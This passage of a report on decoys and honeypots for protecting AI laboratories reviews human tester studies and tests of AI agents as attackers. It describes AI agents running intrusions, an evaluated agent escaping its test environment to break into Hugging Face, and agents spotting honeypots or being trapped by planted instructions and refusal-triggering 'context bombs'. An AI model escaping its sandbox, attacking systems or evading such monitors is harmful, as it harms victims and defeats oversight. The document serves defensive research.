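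In an early case study, a team of three testers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they knew nothing about the decoys, which were simple fakes and made up 19% of the machines in their part of the network. The testers aimed 83% of their exploits (attempts to use a software flaw) at the decoys, so the average decoy received about 20 times as many attempts as the average real machine.

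This is far more than random choice would produce. The testers concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable, which appeared to run Windows XP. Repeated attempts probably raised the figure too, because the testers tended to blame failed exploits on their typing or their tools rather than suspect the machine.

Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The testers became more cautious and switched from attacking Windows XP machines to attacking Windows 7 machines, but this didn't help, because the network had real and fake machines of both kinds. Before the third attack, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The testers confidently labelled some real machines as fake and never worked out that all of them were real.

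For the last attack, the researchers gave the testers the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The testers still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they knew what set off the alarms. They avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending nothing over the network. The user guide helped them far more than the warning about decoys, so defenders should take more care to hide how the alarms work than to hide that decoys exist.

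### The Tularosa study

Three people who learn from each round can't provide a reliable rate. The later Tularosa study had 139 professional testers, and its designers, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, believed it was the largest of its kind. Each tester worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them, leaving out two sessions that had gone wrong and one person who didn't meet the criteria.

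Every copy of the network had 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers warned two groups that there might be deception on the network, but only one of these groups had decoys.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported per person | Average time to first decoy alarm | People who tried to log in to a decoy |
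|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | – | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 20.6 minutes | 22 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 11.7 minutes | 11 |

All 60 people who faced decoys set off an alarm before they reported breaking into a real machine. This suggests that the true rate for similar testers on a similar network is probably above 95%. The test's design made the result almost inevitable, because half of the machines were fake and a single packet sent to any of them raised the lowest level of alarm, so an ordinary network scan was enough.

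The testers' choice of targets is more informative, and it suggests that *r* was close to zero. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, about what random choice would produce when half of the machines are fake. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

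Testers who received the warning set off their first alarm sooner and aimed one common attack program at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for testers who weren't warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers were hunting for the deception. However, only half as many warned testers as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers attribute this to slower progress, since the warned testers kept setting off other alarms, but some may have been more careful about machines they suspected. Opening a fake model file is more like logging in than scanning, so a warning might also make a thief less likely to open one.

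Decoys also seem to have reduced the number of successful attacks. The averages in the table differ in the expected direction, but the paper's combined average for the two groups with decoys, 1.4, is lower than either group's own average, possibly because the researchers removed extreme results separately for each comparison. The gap between the two groups without decoys could be due to chance, since the warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

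For an AI developer, the most relevant result is how many testers stole files. Screen recordings showed 13 people taking valuable system files from networks without decoys and six taking them from networks with decoys. If decoys had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, though the paper's discussion calls the difference significant. Nobody was defending the network, so the difference came from the testers' wasted effort rather than from the alarms. A real defender who acted on the alarms might have stopped more thefts.

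The testers had reasons to be less careful than real intruders. They faced no consequences, and they had one day for a job that normally took more than half of them a week or longer. They also had instructions to gather as much information as they could, which encouraged them to search widely. All were people rather than AI agents, and all worked for American companies. But the decoys were about as simple as decoys can be, and more realistic ones might have fooled testers for longer.

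A separate experiment, the Moonraker study, placed several kinds of deception on the computers participants were using. Ferguson-Walter reports that deception significantly reduced the number of people who completed their task. Participants also spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

### What makes people open a decoy document

An intruder can scan a thousand machines in minutes, but has to choose which documents to open. In 2009, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, listed seven properties of a good decoy document:

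- Believable: a person shown the decoy and a real document picks the real one only half the time, as if guessing.
- Enticing: an intruder is as likely to choose it as the documents they came for.
- Conspicuous: it takes few steps to find, like a file on the desktop.
- Variable: an intruder who has seen all the other decoys still can't recognise this one.
- Detectable: opening or using it almost always raises an alarm.
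- Non-interfering: staff can still find their real documents as easily as before.
- Differentiable: staff can always tell that it is fake.

The first four properties affect the chance that an intruder opens a decoy. Believability lowers *r*. Intruders pick enticing and conspicuous decoys more often, and variety prevents an intruder who recognizes one decoy from using it to recognize the rest.

The formula would need another factor for detectability, the chance that an opened decoy sends a signal. Bowen and colleagues asked people to open 26 documents containing beacons, and 21 sent a signal. The others mostly failed because people opened them in programs such as Google Docs or Apple's Preview, which did not run the beacon. If decoys in the 45-file folder worked only 80% of the time, the chance of an alarm would fall from 51% to 43%.

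The last two properties protect staff, but they are hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to hide honeypots from most employees, because people can't recognise decoys they don't know exist. A laboratory can avoid the conflict by putting decoys where staff have no reason to go.

Bowen and colleagues argue that making a decoy document believable can matter less than making it enticing. If opening the document raises the alarm, realising afterwards that it is fake doesn't help the intruder, so the document needs an interesting name more than convincing contents.

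In one test of whether intruders touch decoys, researchers posted login details for several machines on internet forums, in messages that looked like a beginner's mistake. The machines contained ordinary personal files and decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". In the first week, 20 people logged in, and nearly all looked at the decoys early in their visit. Only five set off an alarm, because the alarms depended on visitors using the fake accounts they found. Alarms on the files themselves would have caught many more.

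The test is weaker evidence of how professional thieves behave. Some of the 20 visitors may have been just curious, and an experienced intruder might hesitate to open a file called "stolen passwords". NVIDIA's "super_secret_model.pkl" has the same problem. A name that follows the laboratory's own naming pattern would attract less suspicion.

### Trials in British organisations

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested decoys in working organisations, where real intruders might encounter them. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that a year of testing involved 121 organisations, 14 suppliers and ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment. Most organisations thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack.

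These opinions don't show how often intruders touch decoys. The NCSC found a lack of outcome-based measures, and the published findings don't include a detection rate. The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys can miss attacks, give organisations a false sense of security or let intruders in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes plans for a much larger programme. The NCSC wants at least 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens. This could provide the missing data on what share of intruders touch decoys, provided that the organisations also record break-ins in which the intruder touched none.

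About 90% of the organisations preferred not to say publicly that they use decoys. The NCSC suggests that these organisations may be missing an advantage, because attackers who expect deception become less confident. The Tularosa results support this only in part. Testers who were warned of deception did no better at avoiding network alarms, but fewer of them tried to log in to decoys. An organisation that relies on fake files and accounts may therefore lose more by announcing its decoys than one that relies on fake machines.

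Ferguson-Walter says there is little public evidence that individual commercial decoy products work, and no standard test for comparing them. She suspects that suppliers see publishing results only as a risk to their sales, and that customers don't ask for the results.

### The Resecurity case

In early January 2026, a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed on Telegram that it had broken into Resecurity, a cybersecurity company, and taken employee records, internal chats and client lists. Resecurity replied that the intruders had reached only a honeypot containing synthetic data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resecurity denies ShinyHunters breach claim, says attackers hit synthetic honeypot* (2026).

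Resecurity's *Synthetic Data* reports that in November 2025 the company noticed somebody probing its public services, and that the intruder had also targeted an employee who had no access to sensitive information. Resecurity then set up a bait account, which the intruder used to log in to an imitation of one of the company's applications, according to ITPro's *Cyber crime group claims successful attack on security firm*. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot* adds that Resecurity planted the account on an underground marketplace and kept the imitation separate from its real systems.

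In *Resecurity Caught ShinyHunters in Honeypot*, Paganini (2026) reports that Resecurity's bait combined data from earlier breaches with text generated by OpenAI's tools. Between 12 and 24 December, the intruder sent more than 188,000 requests trying to copy it. Resecurity says it passed information about the activity to the police and internet providers.

Much of the press coverage relies on Resecurity's own statements. For example, BetaNews' *Resecurity says security breach was nothing more than hackers duped* quotes the company's explanation that the intruders' screenshots came from the honeypot. The company had an interest in giving that explanation because it needed to reassure customers that nobody had stolen their data and because it sells a honeypot product, which it advertises in *AI-Powered Cyber Deception*.

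DataBreaches.Net, a news site about data theft, made the most useful outside check. The intruders insisted to the site that the data was real, but it found no evidence of this (*Threat actors insisted that Resecurity's honeypot was real data*). SecurityWeek also notes that the group deleted its announcement. Together, these reports make Resecurity's account credible, though the deletion alone proves little.

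The intruders' identity is less certain. Some reports named ShinyHunters, a group that overlaps with Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, but Techzine notes that a ShinyHunters spokesperson denied taking part.

If the account is right, fake data kept real criminals busy for almost two weeks and convinced them that they had succeeded. The case doesn't help estimate how likely a decoy is to raise an alarm, because Resecurity had already noticed the intruder and built the decoy for them, while a company that doesn't know it has an intruder has to guess where to put one.

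### AI decoys compared with conventional ones

The experiments used fake machines and documents as decoys. The decoys an AI developer might use have to imitate different things, and a mistake can have different consequences.

| | Conventional fake machines and documents | Fake weights and datasets | Fake model servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must imitate | Replies to a scan, or a document's name and contents | A name and size, then a header, and working behaviour if the thief runs the model | Answers to any prompt, which prepared replies can't keep up for long |
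| Cost | Low for machines that only answer scans, high for complete systems | About $2.80 a month to store 140 GB of random weights, but more work if the model has to run | Low with prepared answers, but a live model costs money for every prompt |
| What an alert means | An intruder on the network, or an employee's mistake | Somebody with internal access opened or copied the file, though researchers may open datasets innocently | Probably an intruder on a private network, but usually a scanner on the internet |
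| Danger if captured | Little from a machine that only answers scans, but intruders can attack others from a complete system | None from random weights, but a usable model or a copied header may help a competitor | Free computing for the intruder if a live model runs behind the server |
| Evidence that intruders touch them | Controlled experiments with professional testers | NVIDIA's proof of concept, with no reported deployment, and Resecurity's account of fake company data | Months of logs, mostly of automated scans |

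Some AI decoys are no harder to make than conventional ones. A fake model can be filled with random weights, which look the same as trained ones in a directory listing, whereas a fake memo has to make sense to anyone who reads it.

### Which findings apply to an AI laboratory

The Tularosa findings should apply fairly directly to fake servers inside a laboratory. An intruder who scans the network will contact a decoy model registry or notebook server just as they would any other machine. But if the intruder has a stolen password and reads the locations of the real servers from a settings file, they may never need to scan.

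The evidence on fake keys also applies to AI laboratories, because an AWS key looks the same there as anywhere else. The Grafana intruder tested every key they found, and the Tularosa testers behaved similarly. The researchers had set up the real machines using a fictitious administrator's account. In the group that had no decoys and no warning, 53% tried to use this account, compared with 25% in the group that had both. The account worked, but the result is still relevant to fake accounts because intruders can't tell the difference until they try one.

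Thieves may not choose among model files the way the testers chose among machines. Copying a large model takes longer than scanning 100 machines, so a thief will probably copy only a few models, which makes *k* small. If a laboratory has nine real models and one decoy, a thief who copies one at random has a 10% chance of taking the decoy.

Few thieves would choose a model at random, however. A thief who wants the model that customers use can go straight to it, but one who wants the laboratory's next model may not know its name or whether it exists, and has to look for something promising. A decoy such as "heron-2-preview" therefore protects unreleased models much better than released ones.

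It is also uncertain whether thieves would blame themselves when a fake model fails. In the Tularosa study, testers who didn't know about the decoys kept repeating attacks that couldn't work. Screen recordings of their attempts to use one common exploit contained 3,015 failure messages, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. A thief with a garbled model might download it again. But a thief can examine a stolen file for months, whereas the testers had one day.

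None of these experiments planted fake weights or training data to see whether an intruder would take them. In the AURA simulations, the thief already had the data, and the readers of WE-FORGE's patents could see all the versions. These tests measured how well a fake survives inspection.

Researchers could fill this gap with a version of the Tularosa study set in an imitation AI laboratory. They would tell half the testers the name of the model to steal and ask the other half to find the most valuable one. With 30 people in each group, they could estimate the share of each group that opened a decoy to within about 18 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show whether decoys catch most thieves who have to search and almost none who know which model they want.

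## Do decoys work when the attacker is an AI agent?

AI agents already carry out real intrusions. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did roughly 80–90% of the work, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

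An agent searches a network differently from the human testers in the Tularosa study. It can read everything a command returns, several copies can follow different leads at once, and it loses little time on a false lead. If a false trail takes a person an hour and an agent a minute, ten such trails would take the person more than a working day, one agent ten minutes, and ten copies working in parallel one minute.

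A decoy can raise an alarm without diverting the agent. It raises an alarm if the agent touches it, however briefly, but diverts the agent only if the agent then misses the real target or reaches it much later. In the folder of 45 files, five of them decoys, a person who opened six files and recognised 80% of decoys had about a 13% chance of setting off an alarm. An agent that was equally good at recognising decoys but considered all 45 files would have a 67% chance, if it judged each decoy separately. It would also have read the 40 real files, so the decoys would not have diverted it even if one raised an alarm.

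### Horizon3's test of 21 models

The broadest comparison of AI models with people is *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper by Prinos, Brush and Denton that the security company Horizon3 published in July 2026. The researchers showed 21 models from ten providers 174 descriptions of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs. Some lines were harmless, some revealed real weaknesses and some were traps. Each model had to mark the lines worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps. The models made 10,962 decisions, or three per model for each description. The human results come from an earlier study, in which Kahlhofer and colleagues gave the exercise to 47 people.

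| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the trap, all descriptions | 78.5% | 37% |
| – in file listings | 82% | 42% |
| – in web server settings files | 87% | 54% |
| – in replies from web servers | 84% | 36% |
| – in requests to web servers | 70% | 30% |
| Correctly identified real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

The models chose traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate. They may have marked nearly everything that looked vulnerable, which would make the traps useful as alarms but would not show much about how well the models can tell a decoy from a real target.

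*Hacking the Hackers* reports that when a model's written reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model attacked it anyway in 73.4% of cases and avoided it in 20%. The paper calls this the "recognition–action gap", but in one of its examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which it took for a real server. The 73.4% may therefore include cases where a model spotted one trap and fell for another.

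The researchers also found almost no relationship between how often a model mentioned traps and how often it attacked them, with a rank correlation of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 73% of the time (p = 0.73). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%. However, 21 models are too few to settle the question, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5.

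In both the Claude Opus and GPT families, newer models attacked a smaller share of the traps, a trend the white paper doesn't discuss. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked 92% of them, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%, while GPT-5.4 attacked 82% and GPT-5.5 72%. All of these rates are still about twice the human rate.

Traps diverted people, reducing their attacks on real weaknesses by 22%. For the models, the white paper reports a 9.9% increase in such attacks, which was not statistically significant. It explains that an agent working in parallel takes both the bait and the real target. That may well be true of agents, but the models in this test did not work in parallel.

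In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a reading of the study from August 2026, Bob Rudis, who writes as hrbrmstr, accepts the main result and concludes that security teams relying on distraction may be preparing for the wrong kind of adversary. But he stresses that the test was narrow. Each model answered a single fixed prompt, without tools or memory, and judged only what an attacker would see at the start of an intrusion. The models also only marked lines as worth attacking and did not carry out any attacks.

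Horizon3 is a vendor, and it wrote the white paper for corporate security chiefs. The newest models it tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did not test Google's Gemini models or Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and it published too early to include OpenAI's Astra.

hrbrmstr considers one conflict with other research especially important. Tracebit, the maker of decoys, repeated the Tularosa study with AI agents and found that telling an agent about possible decoys sharply reduced its success. Opus 4.7 was among the models with a large drop. Horizon3's models did not become cautious in this way, even though their instructions told them to look for traps. A possible reason is that marking a trap had no consequences for them, whereas an agent on a live network may abandon a real target that it suspects. The Horizon3 researchers themselves ask for a separate experiment on this.

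### Alarms on live networks

Tests in which agents carry out attacks support the use of decoys as alarms. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 attacks by ten models on a test network that Tracebit built in Amazon's cloud. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator control. In 95.9% of the runs, a decoy alerted the defender before the attack succeeded, and the median alert came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. Tracebit had a large stake in this result, because it calls AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like itself.

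Eight minutes may be too short for a person on call to read an alert, understand it and cut off access. Defenders have longer to protect large files, since copying the hypothetical laboratory's 140 gigabytes of weights would still take an agent 19 minutes. But an agent can copy a key or a research memo in an instant, so protecting those requires an automatic response.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a system on Google's cloud that blocks attackers from the real service when they log in to a honeypot. It blocked an attacker within 303 milliseconds, while another client completed all of its 100 requests. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a simpler demonstration by a honeypot company, in which Claude Code's first network scan reached a honeypot and triggered an automatic block on the agent's address. These trials show that a fast response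 is possible, but each consists of only one or two runs.

Ghifiardi also found that an agent can miss decoys. He set up an imitation records service with a page that leaked a real access key, and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In both runs with decoys, a small model with 9.7 billion weights read the leaked key, took the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. When Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, an even smaller model used it in 19 of 20 runs. Like the keys that hrbrmstr's honeypots gave out, the fake key worked as a decoy because it was where the attacker was already looking.

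In the same laboratory, a legitimate agent set off a new kind of false alarm. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it found the fake one, used that instead and lost its access. Companies whose own AI agents explore their systems can expect similar false alarms. Ghifiardi's system blocked clients for only 15 minutes, which is sensible when the blocked client may be a legitimate agent.

A clear alarm would have helped in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Staff there had to find the successful attack among thousands of weak signals. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026), who writes on Tracebit's site, gives a hypothetical list of 11 steps at which a Tracebit decoy could have raised an alarm. He also quotes a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference,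 in which OpenAI recommended honeytokens mainly for their effect on the attacker. An agent that can't tell whether a key is real or will trigger an alert has a reason to slow down.

### Can a decoy still divert an agent?

Evidence on whether decoys divert agents is less consistent. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) described agents as fast and persistent explorers that "don't stay distracted for long". The company's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reported nine techniques that did delay or mislead them.

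The October tests consisted of 773 runs with seven models. Each agent began with limited access to an Amazon cloud account and had two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain more privileges. Ordinary decoys were already in place as alarms, so the tests measured the effect of the additional traps. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without those traps, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine.

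Most of that improvement came from four models, which reached no objective in 40 runs. Opus still succeeded in three runs out of ten and Astra in eight out of ten. With the traps, Astra completed 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4 and worked for 81 minutes instead of nine, though some of that time came after it had already reached an objective. Against Astra, the strongest attacker in the test, the traps mainly gained time, which is useful only if somebody acts on the alarm. Tracebit acknowledges that it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

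Individual techniques had different effects. One led agents to work on breaking encryption. The model GLM 5.3 then took 31 minutes instead of four to reach its first objective, but it still reached at least one in all ten runs. Another technique was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With this report alone, the same four models succeeded in two runs out of 40, down from 39. Some of them treated the targets as decoys and stopped early. The report is risky, though, because an agent that treated it as false would have a list of the real targets.

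A defender can also divert an agent without persuading it of anything, by redirecting its connection. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, use the alarm itself to do this:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's source code, predicts up to ten places an attacker might try, and designs fake pages and keys.
2. During an attack, a router treats a visitor as an attacker once they use a fake key, open a fake page or send a suspicious request to one of the predicted places.
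3. From then on, the router sends that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a fake secret.

Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in five with it. Roh and colleagues had designed the defence using those tasks and that attacker, so the result probably overstates how well it works. They then tested it against ARTEX, the attack program that Amazon found stealing keys. On 20 tasks not used in the design, ARTEX succeeded in 15 without the defence and none with it. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX carried out a working attack on the copy.

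With this kind of diversion, requests that arrive before the router identifies the attacker still reach the real application. Each attacker in the tests had a separate entrance, so the router always knew which requests belonged together. An attacker who returned with a new identity would start again as an ordinary visitor. Even so, the routing seems far more effective than placing a decoy beside a real weakness and hoping that the agent prefers it. AgentTrap, which Roh and colleagues cite, placed decoys this way and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

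ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks with the defence in place. In five of those reports, it correctly called another item a decoy, much as Kimi K2.5 did in Horizon3's test.

A test of whether decoys prevent theft must also compare them with simply fixing the flaw. Ghifiardi ran the records service in three ways: with the leak open, with the leak closed, and with the leak replaced by a fake key. The agent stole the records in all 20 runs with the leak open and in none of the others. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the fake key added only an alarm. Comparing only the open leak with the fake key would have credited the decoy with the effect of the repair. However, owners can close only the leaks they know about, and Roh and colleagues' defence is meant for flaws that nobody has found yet.

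### Traps designed for language models

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes traps designed around the weaknesses of language models, unlike ordinary decoys, which would also work on a person. It lists seven weaknesses, including a preference for leads that look like textbook examples, a limited memory, trust in whatever text the agent finds, and safeguards that a defender can trigger on purpose. The paper's 15 techniques hide real assets, expose the agent, or keep it busy until it gives up. For example, a password can contain unusual characters that look normal to a person but that a language model copies differently. The password entered can then reveal whether a person or a model used it.

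Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report protecting all 11 deliberately vulnerable practice machines they tested. With so few machines, the true success rate for similar ones could be as low as about 72%. The attackers are also dated. One weakness their techniques exploit is a habit of following each lead until it is exhausted, which they observed in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One attack program of that period kept only its last five commands in its chat history. Later agents seem to take the bait and then move on, so techniques that depend on this habit may no longer work.

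They also assume that no human steps in when an agent gets stuck. A person who restarted the agent with better instructions might get it past the trap, although the alarm would already have gone off. Some of their techniques lead the agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's machine, which carries the same legal risk as NVIDIA's beacon.

Tracebit developed the idea of triggering safeguards into what it calls a context bomb, a short text inside a decoy about a subject the model's developer has trained it to refuse, such as dangerous biology. When the agent reads the decoy, an alarm goes off and the model often stops working, which halts the attack rather than diverting it. In Tracebit's July tests, with 152 runs and five models, the average rate at which agents gained administrator control fell from 57% to 5%, and the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 93% to zero. Agents sometimes completed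 a lesser attack first, but no attack succeeded without setting off an alarm.

A context bomb relies on safeguards that the attacker's model may not have. Tracebit had not tested the method on abliterated models, which no longer refuse requests. The bomb could also stop the defender's own AI assistant if it read the decoy. The decoy's alarm is likely to remain useful for longer than the bomb because it works even if the attacker's model has no safeguards.

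Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, reports similarly large effects. Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* describes tests in which several AI attack systems each had two hours to break into a controlled network. The strongest defence cut the attackers' success by more than 95% compared with a network without decoys. Traps meant to disrupt a model's reasoning affected more than two-thirds of the attackers' decisions.

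These numbers are weak evidence because Sant-Miller doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and the article ends by introducing Booz Allen's own product. The strongest defence also combined traps with automatic controls that could isolate a machine or block a connection, so part of the 95% may come from alarms that led to a block rather than from traps that misled the agents.

### Honeypots that identify AI agents

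Researchers who run public honeypots rarely know whether a visitor is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. Amazon, for example, had only moderate confidence that the visitor to its fake MCP server was an agent. Reworr and Volkov, working with Palisade Research, built a honeypot to find out. As Tracebit explains, it contains hidden instructions addressed to a language model. A visitor who follows them may be an agent, since an ordinary script can't understand them. The honeypot then measures how quickly the visitor responds, because a person who followed them would take longer than a model.

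This test works less well as developers train models to ignore instructions in other people's text. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a fake MCP server that offers access keys only to visitors that name their model and write a description of each action. If the name is missing or unusable, the defender can compare the style of the descriptions with samples from known models.

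The server also delays some replies and monitors how the visitor reacts. This helps identify the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The method picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of cases and the right harness out of four in 92%. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing style still helped identify the model. Style comparison can only choose among models it already has samples of, so the server's owner has to keep adding samples from new ones.

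AI agents can also identify honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases with ordinary instructions, and in 97% when it had specific clues about them. A well-known honeypot used without changes may therefore fail to detect a prepared agent. A fake key issued by Amazon itself has far fewer signs that it is a decoy.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues devote a chapter of their May 2026 report to agent honeypots, which they define as decoy systems designed to attract autonomous attackers. They expect agents to vary their methods so much that detectors that look for known attack patterns will quickly go out of date. They also warn that malicious agents may blend in with a company's legitimate ones. A decoy doesn't rely on known patterns, since it reacts to any contact, whatever the method. Ghifiardi's false alarm suggests that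 it is less help in telling malicious agents from legitimate ones.

They recommend public funding for research on agent honeypots, incentives for companies to develop them, and an effort by existing honeypot operators to record agent activity. The last should be the quickest. Policymakers have almost no data on how common AI agent attackers are, and testing for agents on servers like Ollure would begin to provide it.

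### What further tests would have to show

An experiment could show that decoys work as alarms against current models only if it found that an alert nearly always came before the theft, early enough for a response, even when the agents expected decoys. The same decoys would also have to trigger no alerts while a company's own agents did their normal work.

Showing that decoys divert agents is harder. Agents would have to steal less from a network with decoys than from an equally secure one without them, and that difference would have to persist as models improve. The declining trap rates in Horizon3's data and Astra's eight successes out of ten are reasons to doubt that it will persist. Someone who doesn't sell decoys should run the same tests on each new generation of models.

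These experiments also need more runs. If an agent fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 failures in a row.

None of these tests offered an agent fake model weights. Such an experiment would cost much less with agents than with professional testers. Astra's runs against all nine of Tracebit's additional traps cost an average of about $22 each in model fees. At that price, researchers could send 200 agents into an imitation AI laboratory, telling only half of them the name of the model to steal, for about $4,400 plus the cost of building the laboratory. They could then estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of each group that took the decoy.
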